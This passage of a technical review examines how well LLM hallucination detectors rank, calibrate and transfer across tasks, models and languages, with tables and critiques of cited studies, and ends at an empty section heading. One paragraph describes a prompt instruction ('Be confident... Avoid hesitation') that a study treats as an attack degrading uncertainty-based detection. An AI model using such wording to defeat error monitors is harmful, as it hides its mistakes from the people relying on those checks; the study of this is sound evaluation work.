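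Chauhan and colleagues report only AUROC for these tests, which measures ranking, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee usable scores. GPT-4o mini answered 89% of the HotpotQA questions correctly but only 8% of the SimpleQA questions. A logistic regression fitted on HotpotQA, where most answers were correct, would probably give SimpleQA answers scores that are far too high, even if it ranked them correctly. The paper leaves open whether the method transfers between fields, such as from maths to general facts, or between models.

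### The calibration result

The best combination also had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in 29 of 32 settings. This is weak evidence for the value of combining, because the study fitted the combinations, but not the single signals, to graded answers.

The study's figures point to calibration as the source of the improvement. On SimpleQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted average and the logistic regression use the same signals and both have an AUROC of 0.83, so they rank answers about equally well. But the weighted average has an ECE of 0.42 and the logistic regression 0.08, because only the logistic regression calibrates its output. Platt scaling could do that for a single signal. The 29 wins are therefore a reason to calibrate a score, but without a comparison against calibrated single signals, they don't show that the score needs several inputs.

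### Combining on a laptop

Another combination takes much less computation and needs only a source text, not extra answers. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) tested four small detectors on an Apple laptop without using a graphics card. It used HaluEval's questions, dialogues and summaries, with 1,000 examples per task for tuning and 2,000 for testing.

Their combination is a weighted average of an NLI score and a measure of how similar the answer and the source are in meaning:

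score = α × (1 − entailment probability) + (1 − α) × similarity

A higher score means a higher risk. After tuning, α was 0.4 for questions, 0.9 for dialogue and 0.3 for summaries. The table gives AUROC for each task. BERTScore, in the third row, compares texts word by word, taking each word's context into account.

| Detector | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | Answers per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
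| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 | about 900 |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 | 58 |
| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 | 62 |
| NLI | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 | 3.9 |
| Similarity and NLI combined | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 | 3.7 |

The combination leads the next best detector by 5.2 points on questions and 3.6 on dialogue. Faujdar and Kadvani resampled the test answers 2,000 times and found 95% intervals of 3.2 to 7.3 points for questions and 1.5 to 5.7 for dialogue, so chance is unlikely to explain either lead on this data. On summaries, the lead is 0.7 points, with an interval that includes zero. Adding the similarity measure to NLI barely slows the program, so the objection about running time doesn't apply here.

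The sign of the similarity term is a bigger worry. The formula rates an answer as more suspect when it resembles the source, because ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers to sound plausible and they tend to overlap with the source more than the good ones do. In ordinary use, an invented detail may well make an answer less like its source, and the term would then push the score the wrong way. The gain is largest on the questions, where similarity has a weight of 0.6, and much of it may come from how HaluEval was built. The dialogue result depends less on similarity, which has a weight of 0.1 there.

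The results on summaries were near chance because the NLI detector received only the first 800 characters of the source, and the median document has 3,458. Doubling the limit raised the detector's AUROC from 0.567 to 0.629, but doubling the limit again lowered AUROC to 0.577 because the text then exceeded the length the model was configured for.

Faujdar and Kadvani then split each document into chunks and compared every summary sentence with every chunk, much as AlignScore does. Averaging the sentences' best match scores raised AUROC to 0.683, and taking the lowest of those scores gave 0.633. This took about twenty times as many NLI comparisons, so checking 2,000 summaries would take around three hours instead of nine minutes. The extra comparisons improved one signal by 11.6 points, while adding a second signal had gained less than one point. This is a reason to use any spare computing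 time to make sure each signal covers the whole input before adding another.

### Combinations that failed

*PARALLAX* provides the main evidence against combining signals. It used logistic regression to combine four of its own probes, and compared the result with the best single probe. The combination did worse by 3.1 points on TruthfulQA, 2.0 on the legal questions and 6.2 on RAGTruth, but better by 4.1 on HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that combining weak signals amplifies noise, as the random partner does in the example above. All four probes also use the same activations, so their errors are likely to overlap.

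Other figures in the paper make the experiment hard to trust. One of the four probes scores 0.97 alone on the legal questions because of the answers in the prompt, yet the combination that includes it scores 0.51. A properly fitted logistic regression would have used that probe, whether or not its signal was legitimate. The same probe scores 0.966 on HaluBench, above the combination's 0.956, so the reported gain there disappears when the combination is compared with all four probes. The results show that a combination can score lower than one of its inputs, but the fitting may be the cause.

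Combining different layers of one model seems to add very little. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) averages the predictions of probes on several layers. The average beat the best single layer in all nine conditions, but only by 0.04 to 0.86 points.

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, had six open models judge 800 answers from real chats and tried three majority votes. None beat the best single judge, which had an F1 of 63.9%. The best vote, among three models, had 62.7%. They suspect that the judges' errors are correlated but don't measure the correlation.

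Their published figures allow a rough check of whether the three judges made errors independently. If they had, the vote would have produced about 63 false alarms, based on how often each judge wrongly flagged a good answer, but it produced 110. The vote caught 165 of the hallucinated answers, close to the 170 expected from independent judges. So the errors the judges shared were mostly false alarms. Some of these may have been real errors in the answers that the annotators missed, since the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

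*Grounding Probes* blends a better-matched pair of detectors. One is a probe on the activations of a model that reads the answer, and the other is LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported words. On RAGTruth, the blend has an AUROC of 0.924, three points above the probe alone at 0.894, while LettuceDetect alone has 0.864. LettuceDetect is slightly ahead of the probe on business descriptions, at 0.897 against 0.880, but far behind on summaries, at 0.746 against 0.838. The blend doesn't require generating extra answers, and it still reaches 0.915 when the reading model has only 3 billion parameters. But RAGTruth's annotators missed many hallucinations, and this test can't show whether both detectors miss them too.

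## Whether a score carries over to other tasks and models

Many of the results so far come from detectors trained and tested on RAGTruth, but a company's own answers will differ from RAGTruth's. A difference between the data used to build a detector and the data it later scores is called a distribution shift. It can come from a new task (including a new subject or language), a new model under test or a new error rate. Any of these can make a threshold wrong. A new task or model can also change how well the detector ranks answers, which is harder to fix.

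Trained detectors are the most at risk of not carrying over to other tasks and models. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection studies, concludes that more supervision often makes a detector more accurate on familiar data but less transferable.

### What each change does to a score

The detector in the first section's table scored 100 answers, 40 of them hallucinated. Suppose we use it in a product where only 5% of answers are hallucinated, and that hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers each keep the same distribution of scores.

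| Score | Share good at a 40% error rate | Share good at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 58% |

Out of 1,000 answers, a threshold of 0.5 now flags 30 of the 50 hallucinated ones and 95 good ones. Recall is still 0.60 and AUROC is still 0.78, but precision has dropped from 0.80 to 0.24. Flagging only the answers scored 0.1 would raise precision to 0.42, the highest value any threshold gives.

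Correcting the probabilities is easier. If someone knows the share of good answers at each score under the old error rate, the new share follows from:

new odds = old odds × (new ratio of good to bad answers / old ratio)

Among old answers with a score of 0.3, the odds of a good answer were 25 to 75, or 0.33. The ratio of good to bad answers overall rises from 1.5 to 19, so the new odds at that score are 0.33 × 19/1.5 = 4.2, which means 81% of these answers are good. This correction requires only an estimate of the new error rate, but it fails if the new answers are also harder or easier to judge.

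A new task or model can shift all the scores or reorder them. Suppose a checker trained on prose scores every answer about a structured record 0.3 too low. The shift doesn't change how those answers rank against each other, and lowering the threshold by 0.3 corrects for it. But if the data mixes prose and records, no single threshold suits both, and the overall ranking gets worse. If the checker scores good answers about records lower than bad ones, no threshold will separate them correctly.

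### Seven methods on six tasks

The broadest test on new tasks is SHAM-Bench, in which Huang and Lane ran seven detection methods on 6,461 human-labelled answers. Five of the methods mark individual words. The table gives their F1 for hallucinated words, the average over the six tasks, and the standard deviation between tasks.

| Task | PsiloQA | LettuceDetect | RAGTruth 13B | FAVA | GPT-5-mini |
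|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with context | 0.072 | 0.833 | 0.865 | 0.696 | 0.603 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.089 | 0.614 | 0.654 | 0.243 | 0.528 |
| Summaries | 0.359 | 0.541 | 0.469 | 0.376 | 0.495 |
| Open questions | 0.338 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 0.402 |
| Biographies | 0.363 | 0.198 | 0.354 | 0.244 | 0.525 |
| Translations | 0.216 | 0.382 | 0.398 | 0.411 | 0.435 |
| **Average** | 0.239 | 0.482 | 0.518 | 0.381 | 0.498 |
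| **Spread** | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

RAGTruth 13B is the 13-billion-parameter detector that Niu and colleagues trained, and FAVA is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia passages with inserted errors. GPT-5-mini had no special training. It was given the evidence and the answer in a prompt and was instructed to identify the unsupported words. Open questions and biographies came without a source, so Huang and Lane used GPT-5 to retrieve one.

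LettuceDetect scores 0.833 on questions with context but 0.198 on biographies. GPT-5-mini's scores vary much less, and the model leads on open questions, biographies and translations, none of which appear in RAGTruth.

The two remaining methods, MiniCheck and AlignScore, judge whole sentences. At the sentence level, GPT-5-mini has the highest average, 0.691, compared with 0.632 for MiniCheck and 0.595 for AlignScore. AlignScore scores only 0.290 on descriptions of data. It flags too many of these sentences, and Huang and Lane suggest that its training included no structured records.

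### Why the highest average misleads

RAGTruth 13B has the highest average for marking words, but RAGTruth answers make up all of two of the six tasks and part of the summarisation task. On summaries, it scores 0.835 on the RAGTruth portion, 0.323 on FaithBench and 0.357 on an older set. On the six SHAM-Bench test sets that don't come from RAGTruth, RAGTruth 13B averages 0.37 and GPT-5-mini averages 0.46. GPT-5-mini scores higher on five of the six.

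The scoring method also favours detectors that flag little. Huang and Lane compute F1 for each answer and then average the results. Their analysis of clean answers, which contain no hallucinations, implies that a clean answer scores 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. About 696 of the 900 summaries in RAGTruth's test set are clean, so a program that never flagged anything would average about 0.77 across all 900. That is higher than LettuceDetect's 0.695 or GPT-5-mini's 0.541.

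LettuceDetect's drop on biographies reflects both a new task and a near absence of answers without hallucinations, which it could get right by flagging nothing. F1 also depends on the threshold, so we can't tell from these results how much of the drop comes from poorer ranking and how much a new threshold would recover.

Label errors limit the comparison too. GPT-5-mini missed 2,524 of the 10,066 marked spans entirely. Another model, GPT-5.4, attributed 64% of those misses to mistakes in the human labels, but nobody checked its classification by hand.

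### A detector that learned to expect errors

An unusual error rate in the training data can affect a detector, and PsiloQA is an example. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) describes how the dataset was made. Language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o then marked the errors. The models often guessed wrong. In the English data used to train the detector that Huang and Lane tested, 96% of the answers contain a hallucination.

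A classifier learns how common errors are as well as what they look like. When 96% of training answers contain an error, marking something is nearly always right, even if the evidence is weak, and the detector keeps doing this on answers that are mostly clean. On biographies, it finds 99% of the hallucinated words with a precision of 0.24. About 23% of the words in them are hallucinated, so it must be marking nearly every word.

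PsiloQA does best where errors are common, with an F1 of 0.556 on a set of open questions in which a third of the words are hallucinated. By contrast, RAGTruth 13B, which was trained on summaries with few errors, flags too few errors on FaithBench. Huang and Lane advise developers to match the error rate they expect in use and to include enough examples of rare errors, because balancing good and bad answers isn't sufficient.

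### Two small models, four detectors

Sampling methods and token probabilities need little or no training, but they depend on how the model under test behaves. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) examined whether the best detector for one small model is also the best for another. Both models had about three billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each so that the models could run on a phone or laptop. Each model answered 200 TriviaQA questions without a source. The table gives AUROC with 95% intervals.

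| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Word overlap with samples | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |

Semantic entropy ranks last for Llama and first for Qwen. The rank correlation between the two models' rankings is −0.80, where −1 means a complete reversal, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking inverts.

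This is weak evidence of an inversion. With four detectors, two random orderings would have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. Only 12 of Llama's answers and five of Qwen's are labeled correct, so Qwen's AUROC is computed from only 975 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Semantic entropy leads word overlap on Qwen by 0.019, or about 19 pairs, and a single correct answer moving past 19 wrong ones in one detector's ranking would erase that lead. The intervals overlap heavily for both models. Mittal and Mittal acknowledge most of these limits and describe the result as a counterexample, not a general finding. They didn't run the models uncompressed, so the experiment can't show whether compression matters.

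The word-overlap result is more useful, because word overlap was the best detector for Llama and close to the best for Qwen without an NLI classifier. The paper says at one point that this baseline needs no sampling, but its method section describes comparing the answer with five samples. Word overlap therefore reduces the compute needed for the comparisons, but still requires generating the extra answers. Token probabilities require no extra answers or comparisons, and for these models the data can't show whether they perform better or worse than the other detectors.

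Accuracies of 6% and 2.5% look too low for models of this size, and the labelling may be the reason. An answer has to match the reference text closely to count as correct, so a correct answer written as a full sentence can be marked wrong. If that happened often, some of the detectors' AUROC came from recognising short answers.

### Near chance on TruthfulQA

On TruthfulQA, the same four detectors had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59. Mittal and Mittal attribute these low scores to faulty labels, which came from a program that compares the words in each answer with the words in the listed true and false options. Like ROUGE-L, the program can mark a false answer correct because it shares nearly all its words with a true one. It judged about 60% of the models' answers correct, but Mittal and Mittal say such models usually get less than 30% right. They estimate that the program marks about half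 of the wrong answers correct.

Their diagnosis is plausible, but they didn't check the labels by hand or repeat the test with better ones. TruthfulQA's questions also invite common misconceptions, and agreement signals miss a misconception that the model repeats in every sample. Bad labels and repeated mistakes could both have pushed the scores towards chance.

*HalluScan* reports something similar for four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of its six methods, including semantic entropy, gave correct answers slightly higher risk scores than wrong ones. The paper suggests that these models repeat one misconception when wrong but phrase correct answers in varied ways. Over all 600 answers, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.473 before the scores were reversed, only slightly worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. Reversing a score helps only when labelled answers show that it ranks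 correct answers as riskier than wrong ones.

### Probes on new models and new subjects

Internal-state probes can work well on text from models other than the one they were trained on. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes on one model's text and tested them on text from four others. Their AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the original model's text. The probe's own model has to read the other model's answer, which takes extra computation, but there is no need to train a new probe for every model.

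Scores carry over less easily to new subjects and datasets. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* found that every method it considered did no better than chance on unfamiliar data. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also found that detectors based on individual neurons don't carry over between subjects. It recommends collecting labels and retraining for each subject, so a legal assistant that also handles finance would need two detectors and a way to route questions between them.

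Some developers design their scores to carry over. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, simulate a follow-up conversation after each answer and measure how sharply the model's uncertainty fluctuates. They report that the fluctuations are larger after hallucinated answers across different subjects, and that their score carries over better than earlier methods. However, the method has to generate extra turns, which makes it less suitable as a lightweight check. Chauhan and colleagues' combined scores also kept most of their ranking ability, but only between similar datasets, such as two sets of maths problems.

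### New languages

Changing the language often affects a model's error rate more than a detector's ability to rank wrong answers above correct ones. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked four models questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Llama-70B named the capital of Irion County, Texas, correctly in English and German but not in the other three languages. The models' accuracy fell steeply in the languages with less training data, while the drop in the detectors' AUROC was often several times smaller, and sometimes the AUROC rose.

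That result holds for probes trained in the language they are tested on. Probes trained only on English did poorly in other languages, and training on all the languages together closed most of the gap. *CrossHallu* (2026) likewise found that transferring a detector between English and Arabic lowered its performance for every model, while transferring it between two Arabic datasets worked much better.

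The right threshold still depends on the error rate. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* measured consistently higher hallucination rates in languages with less training data. The smallest model had its highest rate in Icelandic, where 60% of its answers contained a hallucination. Separate classifiers trained on synthetic errors produced these rates, so some of the difference between languages may come from the classifiers.

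### Agent transcripts and models from 2026

An agent is a language model that plans and uses tools over many steps, and any step can contain a hallucination. For example, a database may return an author's ID as 5, and the agent may report it as 8. A detector has to compare each step with everything before it, so agent transcripts also test how well it handles long documents.

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into encyclopedia-style texts and agent transcripts in English and Chinese. They asked 14 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether each example contained a hallucination. Half of the examples did. The table gives accuracy in percent, with half credit for "uncertain".

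| Judge | Texts, English | Texts, Chinese | Agents, English | Agents, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 84.4 | 72.3 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 63.1 | 72.4 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1 | 68.6 | 65.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 52.8 | 66.6 | 54.9 |

On Chinese transcripts, 13 of the 14 models scored between 46% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Human reviewers accepted only 84% of the inserted errors in the Chinese transcripts they checked, but a 16% rate of flawed examples is too low to explain scores this close to chance.

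Inserted errors may differ from those that agents make, so Qiu and colleagues compared the judges' results on inserted errors with their results on *AgentHallu* (2026), a set of 693 English agent transcripts with annotated hallucinations. For English texts, accuracy on inserted errors correlated strongly with accuracy on natural ones (0.95). For agent transcripts, the correlation was only 0.17, although recall correlated better, at 0.87. Accuracy on inserted errors is therefore a poor predictor of which model will judge real transcripts most accurately.

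This study tests 2026 models as judges but does not test for hallucinations in their own answers. SHAM-Bench includes summaries from 2024 models such as GPT-4o, and some of its other answers predate large language models. Newer models may make fewer errors, and subtler ones that are harder for a detector to rank correctly. Neither benchmark measures how well a detector performs when both are true.

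### Refitting the threshold

The cheapest remedy is to grade a small batch of local answers and choose a new threshold. A medical imaging study, *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026), gives a sound procedure for testing whether this helps:

1. Draw 10% of the new data at random, between 48 and 102 images in that study, and label it.
2. Choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is recall plus the share of good cases passed, minus 1.
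3. Compare the old and new thresholds on the other 90%.
4. Repeat with many random draws, 200 in that study, and average the results.

Youden's J doesn't depend on the error rate. For the detector in the first section's table, it selects a threshold of 0.5 whether 40% or 5% of the answers are hallucinated. At 5%, three quarters of the flags would be false alarms, so a team with little time for review needs a different goal, such as a minimum precision. Rare errors also make a small batch unreliable, because with five hallucinations in 100 graded answers, each one changes the measured recall by 20 points.

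HalluScan reports a large gain from fitting detection thresholds on the task being tested. Thresholds fitted on multiple-choice questions, where 2.5% of answers were hallucinated, gave an average F1 of 0.41 on search questions and 0.39 on TruthfulQA. Fitting them on those sets instead raised F1 to 0.82 and 0.85. But 74% of the answers to the search questions and 93% of those to TruthfulQA were hallucinated, so flagging every answer would have scored 0.85 and 0.96. Most of the gain came from flagging more answers, so it is weak evidence of how well the detectors tell good answers from bad.

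### Training on local or mixed data

When the ranking has become less accurate, the detector needs new training data. Rykov and colleagues compared LettuceDetect with a detector built on the same base model but trained on PsiloQA. On PsiloQA's English test answers, LettuceDetect had an average precision of 54.2 and the new detector 81.6. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, so the gain reflects better ranking, not just a better threshold. But GPT-4o marked both the training and the test answers, so part of the gain may come from learning how GPT-4o marks answers.

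Training on many languages together also helped. One multilingual detector had higher average precision than separate single-language detectors in all 14 languages, by 8.5 points on average. On Mu-SHROOM, a set with human labels, it was ahead in 12 of 14, by 7.7 points on average. It was also trained on far more examples than any single-language detector, so the variety of languages may not explain all of the improvement.

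Mixing training datasets is less reliable. Rykov and colleagues trained the same model on RAGTruth's questions, on PsiloQA's English data, and on both, then measured average precision on three other English datasets.

| Training data | Mu-SHROOM | HalluEntity | FAVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions | 46.5 | 40.9 | 18.6 |
| PsiloQA | 70.2 | 56.3 | 23.1 |
| Both | 67.3 | 63.4 | 17.4 |

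The mixture does best only on HalluEntity, a set of biographies, and on FAVA-Bench it does worse than either dataset alone. PsiloQA's large lead on Mu-SHROOM is probably due to the same language models having written the answers in both sets. The result suggests that matching the data well to the models under test can matter more than adding data.

Fine-tuning can also make a detector worse on some other datasets. Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 5,000 examples at a time from their own benchmark. Both models improved on new examples from that benchmark and on an outside set of Chinese texts, but got worse on outside sets of English texts and agent transcripts. Tuning only the prompt on very few examples carries a similar risk. Huang and Lane automatically tuned GPT-5-mini's prompt with five examples from each combination of task and dataset. F1 rose from 0.495 to 0.532 on summaries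 but fell from 0.525 to 0.476 on biographies, and the overall average stayed the same.

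## Whether scores predict errors in real use

Choosing a threshold using a product's own answers makes a detector fit that product better, but it doesn't show that the scores still match the errors once customers are using it. To check this, a company needs to score live answers when it gives them, because the model, the documents it draws on and the detector may all change later. People then need to check a random sample of those answers, including some that passed, without seeing the scores. The company also needs to record any corrections, complaints, wrong payments or other outcomes, and compare how often they followed answers with low and high scores.

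Complaints don't reveal errors that users don't notice. A human check can find those errors but doesn't show whether they did any harm. A detector that blocks answers also removes some of the evidence, since users can't complain about answers they never saw. A company can avoid this by recording the detector's scores for a few weeks without acting on them.

### Ten thousand answers

Suppose a detector catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 answers at two error rates.

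| | 20% error rate | 3% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 2,000 | 300 |
| Bad answers flagged | 1,600 | 240 |
| Good answers flagged | 800 | 970 |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | 67% | 20% |
| Bad answers passed | 400 | 60 |
| **Share of passed answers that are bad** | 5.3% | 0.7% |

At the lower error rate, four out of five flags are false alarms. Reviewers who see mostly good answers may start approving flagged answers without reading them closely. If the system instead withholds every flagged answer, it withholds 970 good answers to stop 240 bad ones.

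Many test sets contain a far higher share of errors than a good product's output, so precision on a test set usually overstates precision in live use. *Grounding Probes* reports an F1 of 0.763 for its probe across all of RAGTruth's test answers, but about 0.40 on answers from the two models that hallucinate least, where roughly 10% of answers contain hallucinations. The lower error rate alone would cause part of this drop. For the detector in the table, F1 falls from 0.80 when a third of the answers are bad to 0.59 when a tenth are. The probe's F1 falls further, so the probe may also have more trouble with these two models' answers.

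### Recovering the error rate from the flags

To estimate the error rate from the share of answers that a detector flags, a company has to correct for false alarms and missed errors. If *e* is the error rate, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate, then:

flagged share = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *a*

Solving for *e* gives the correction:

*e* = (flagged share − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

In the first column of the table, the detector flags 24% of the answers, so the corrected error rate is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20. In the second column, it flags 12.1%, which gives a corrected rate of 0.03. Without the correction, the second company would think its error rate was four times as high as it is. For this detector, the flagged share equals the true error rate only when a third of the answers are bad. Leaderboard rates that come from a detector need the same correction.

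*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to language-model judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who proposed it in 1978 for imperfect tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that the judge must do better than guessing. If *d* and *a* are equal, the flags contain no information about the error rate and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable when *d* and *a* are close.

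Even a good detector gives unstable results when errors are rare. If 12.1% of answers are flagged and the false alarm rate is really 12% instead of 10%, the corrected error rate is 0.1%. If it is 8%, the corrected rate is 5.7%. Someone has to estimate the false alarm rate from graded answers, so its uncertainty carries over into the result. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues' 95% margin of error is:

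margin = 1.96 × √( *f*(1 − *f*)/*N* + *e*² × *d*(1 − *d*)/*B* + (1 − *e*)² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*G* ) / (*d* − *a*)

Here *f* is the flagged share of *N* live answers, and *B* and *G* are the numbers of bad and good answers that people have graded. For 10,000 live answers and the same detector, the margins in percentage points are:

| Graded answers | 20% error rate | 3% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad, 100 good | ±7.2 | ±8.2 |
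| 100 bad, 1,000 good | ±3.3 | ±2.8 |

With 200 graded answers, a company whose error rate is 3% can only estimate that the rate is between 0 and 11%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, so grading more good answers reduces it most.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 graded answers are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The corrected accuracy in that example is exactly zero, which shortens the interval because it can't extend below zero. For the same judge with a corrected accuracy of 67%, their formula gives an interval about 17 points wide.

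The correction still works when the error rate changes, as long as the detection and false alarm rates stay the same, but detectors often perform differently on new tasks. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a judge to find recommendations of items that aren't in a catalogue. The judge was wrong on about 2% of films and 22% of Amazon products, so one correction wouldn't suit both. For films, one of the two rates in the formula was estimated from only three graded examples, and three of the four corrected results were below zero.

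The same experiment shows that a judge can measure a system's error rate well without being reliable on individual answers. The judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other across what works out to 200 graded items. The errors partly cancelled out, so the measured rate was off by only four points, although 12% of the verdicts were wrong.

### When a review pays for itself

If an answer has probability *p* of being bad, sending it out unchecked costs *p* times the cost of a missed error, on average. Having a person check it therefore pays when:

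*p* × cost of a missed error > cost of a review

If a review costs $2 of someone's time and a missed error costs the company $40, reviewing an answer saves money on average when the answer has more than a 5% (2/40) chance of containing an error. This cut-off assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only 80% of them, it rises to 6.25%.

The next table applies these costs to the 10,000 answers.

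| Policy | 20% error rate | 3% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $80,000 | $12,000 |
| Review flagged answers | $20,800 | $4,820 |
| Review everything | $20,000 | $20,000 |

At the 20% error rate, answers that pass the detector still have a 5.3% chance of being bad. This is just above the cut-off, so the company should review everything, and the detector saves it no money. At the 3% error rate, reviewing only the flagged answers is by far the cheapest policy, even though most of the flags are wrong. Low precision alone is therefore not a reason to drop a detector.

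The rule compares a probability with a ratio of two costs, so the scores have to be calibrated as well as in the right order. Suppose a detector gives each of 1,000 answers a 97% chance of being good, but only 90% are. Under the rule, they go out unchecked because the predicted 3% chance of error is below the cut-off. The 100 errors cost $4,000, while reviewing all 1,000 answers would have cost $2,000.

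Researchers report calibration errors that are large compared with a 5% cut-off. The expected calibration error is up to 0.06 for Chauhan and colleagues' best combined scores and up to 0.121 on individual tasks in *Grounding Probes*. Because these are averages, a company should check that about 5% of the answers near its own cut-off are bad.

A team with a fixed number of review hours doesn't need calibrated scores, because it can read the riskiest answers first. But without calibration, it can't use the scores to judge whether more hours would be worth paying for.

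### How realistic "in the wild" is

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, is the most systematic study of uncertainty signals under conditions like those of a working product. It tests 19 methods on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini.

One experiment used 500 graded answers to choose thresholds at which each method should catch a given share of the hallucinations. It then applied those thresholds to 1,000 TriviaQA answers, measured the gap between the share caught and the target, and averaged that gap over all targets from 0 to 100%. The table shows the average gap for Llama for each set of questions used to choose the threshold.

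| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Average token probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Agreement between samples (degree matrix) | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Most methods land within five points of their target detection rate when their threshold is calibrated on the same kind of question they are tested on. When the threshold is calibrated on arithmetic questions instead, a method meant to catch 80% of hallucinations could catch little more than half of them. Only four of the 19 methods had an average gap from the target below 0.10 in every combination of model and calibration set.

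The other experiments changed the prompt. Adding three earlier questions and answers to the conversation, or one or two typing errors, made little difference to most methods. An instruction to sound confident did more harm, especially to the methods based on token probabilities with GPT-4o-mini. The wording for Llama begins "Be confident in your responses. Avoid hesitation or uncertainty". A company could easily put this in its own chatbot's instructions, though the paper treats it as an attack.

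These conditions are more realistic than a single clean question, but they are still simulated. The questions come from public datasets with known answers, a program inserted the typing errors, and the earlier conversation consisted of unrelated questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, including its own. The experiments used no live traffic, so they show which changes can make a threshold unreliable but not how often this happens in a real product.

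### An ordering assistant and its judge

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) is the closest thing to a field test. It compares the judge built into a food and drink ordering assistant with a thorough human reading of the transcripts. All three researchers work at Lumivate, the company behind the assistant. The assistant is a real product set up for a Singapore coffee brand, but a program generated the conversations, which were in English and Mandarin and had five to nine customer turns each.

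The judge is a language model that marks each conversation as pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and can add a note about a suspected fault. A separate pass-or-fail check determines whether a conversation counts as a failure. In 100 conversations, this check reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In an earlier batch, Zhang and colleagues credit the check with finding 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). These results are hard to reconcile because the paper's numbering places the earlier batch within the 100 conversations.

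The judge recorded many more suspected faults than these figures show. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about one in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or order confirmation, and the judge filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because the rubric had no category for them. None counted as a failure, because the check registers one only when the assistant crashes, doesn't reply or breaks a fixed rule. The result of zero out of 23 therefore reflects how Lumivate connected the parts more than how well a language model can spot errors. Zhang and colleagues say as much, although they blame the judge in their title.

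Many of the defects aren't hallucinations either. A phantom item in the cart or an invented statistic would count as one, but failing to place a confirmed order would not. The reviewers also excluded one-off faults when they counted recurring problems. The experiment gives good reason for a company to check whether its evaluator's scores lead to any action, but it doesn't provide a detection rate for hallucinations.

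Generated conversations may also be easier for assistants than real ones. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found significantly more hallucinations when assistants talked to people than when they talked to simulated users, and suggested that people ask for finer details, such as a specific web address. But the people marked hallucinations in their own conversations, while outside annotators marked the simulated ones, so some of the difference may come from who did the marking.

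*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) describes a customer-service hallucination judge that learns from human checks. Staff verify the replies the judge flags, while other language models confirm the ones it passes. This is a sensible use of limited human time for producing training data, but it can't measure the judge's detection rate against human review, because no person checks the replies the judge passes.

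### Clinical notes and legal chats

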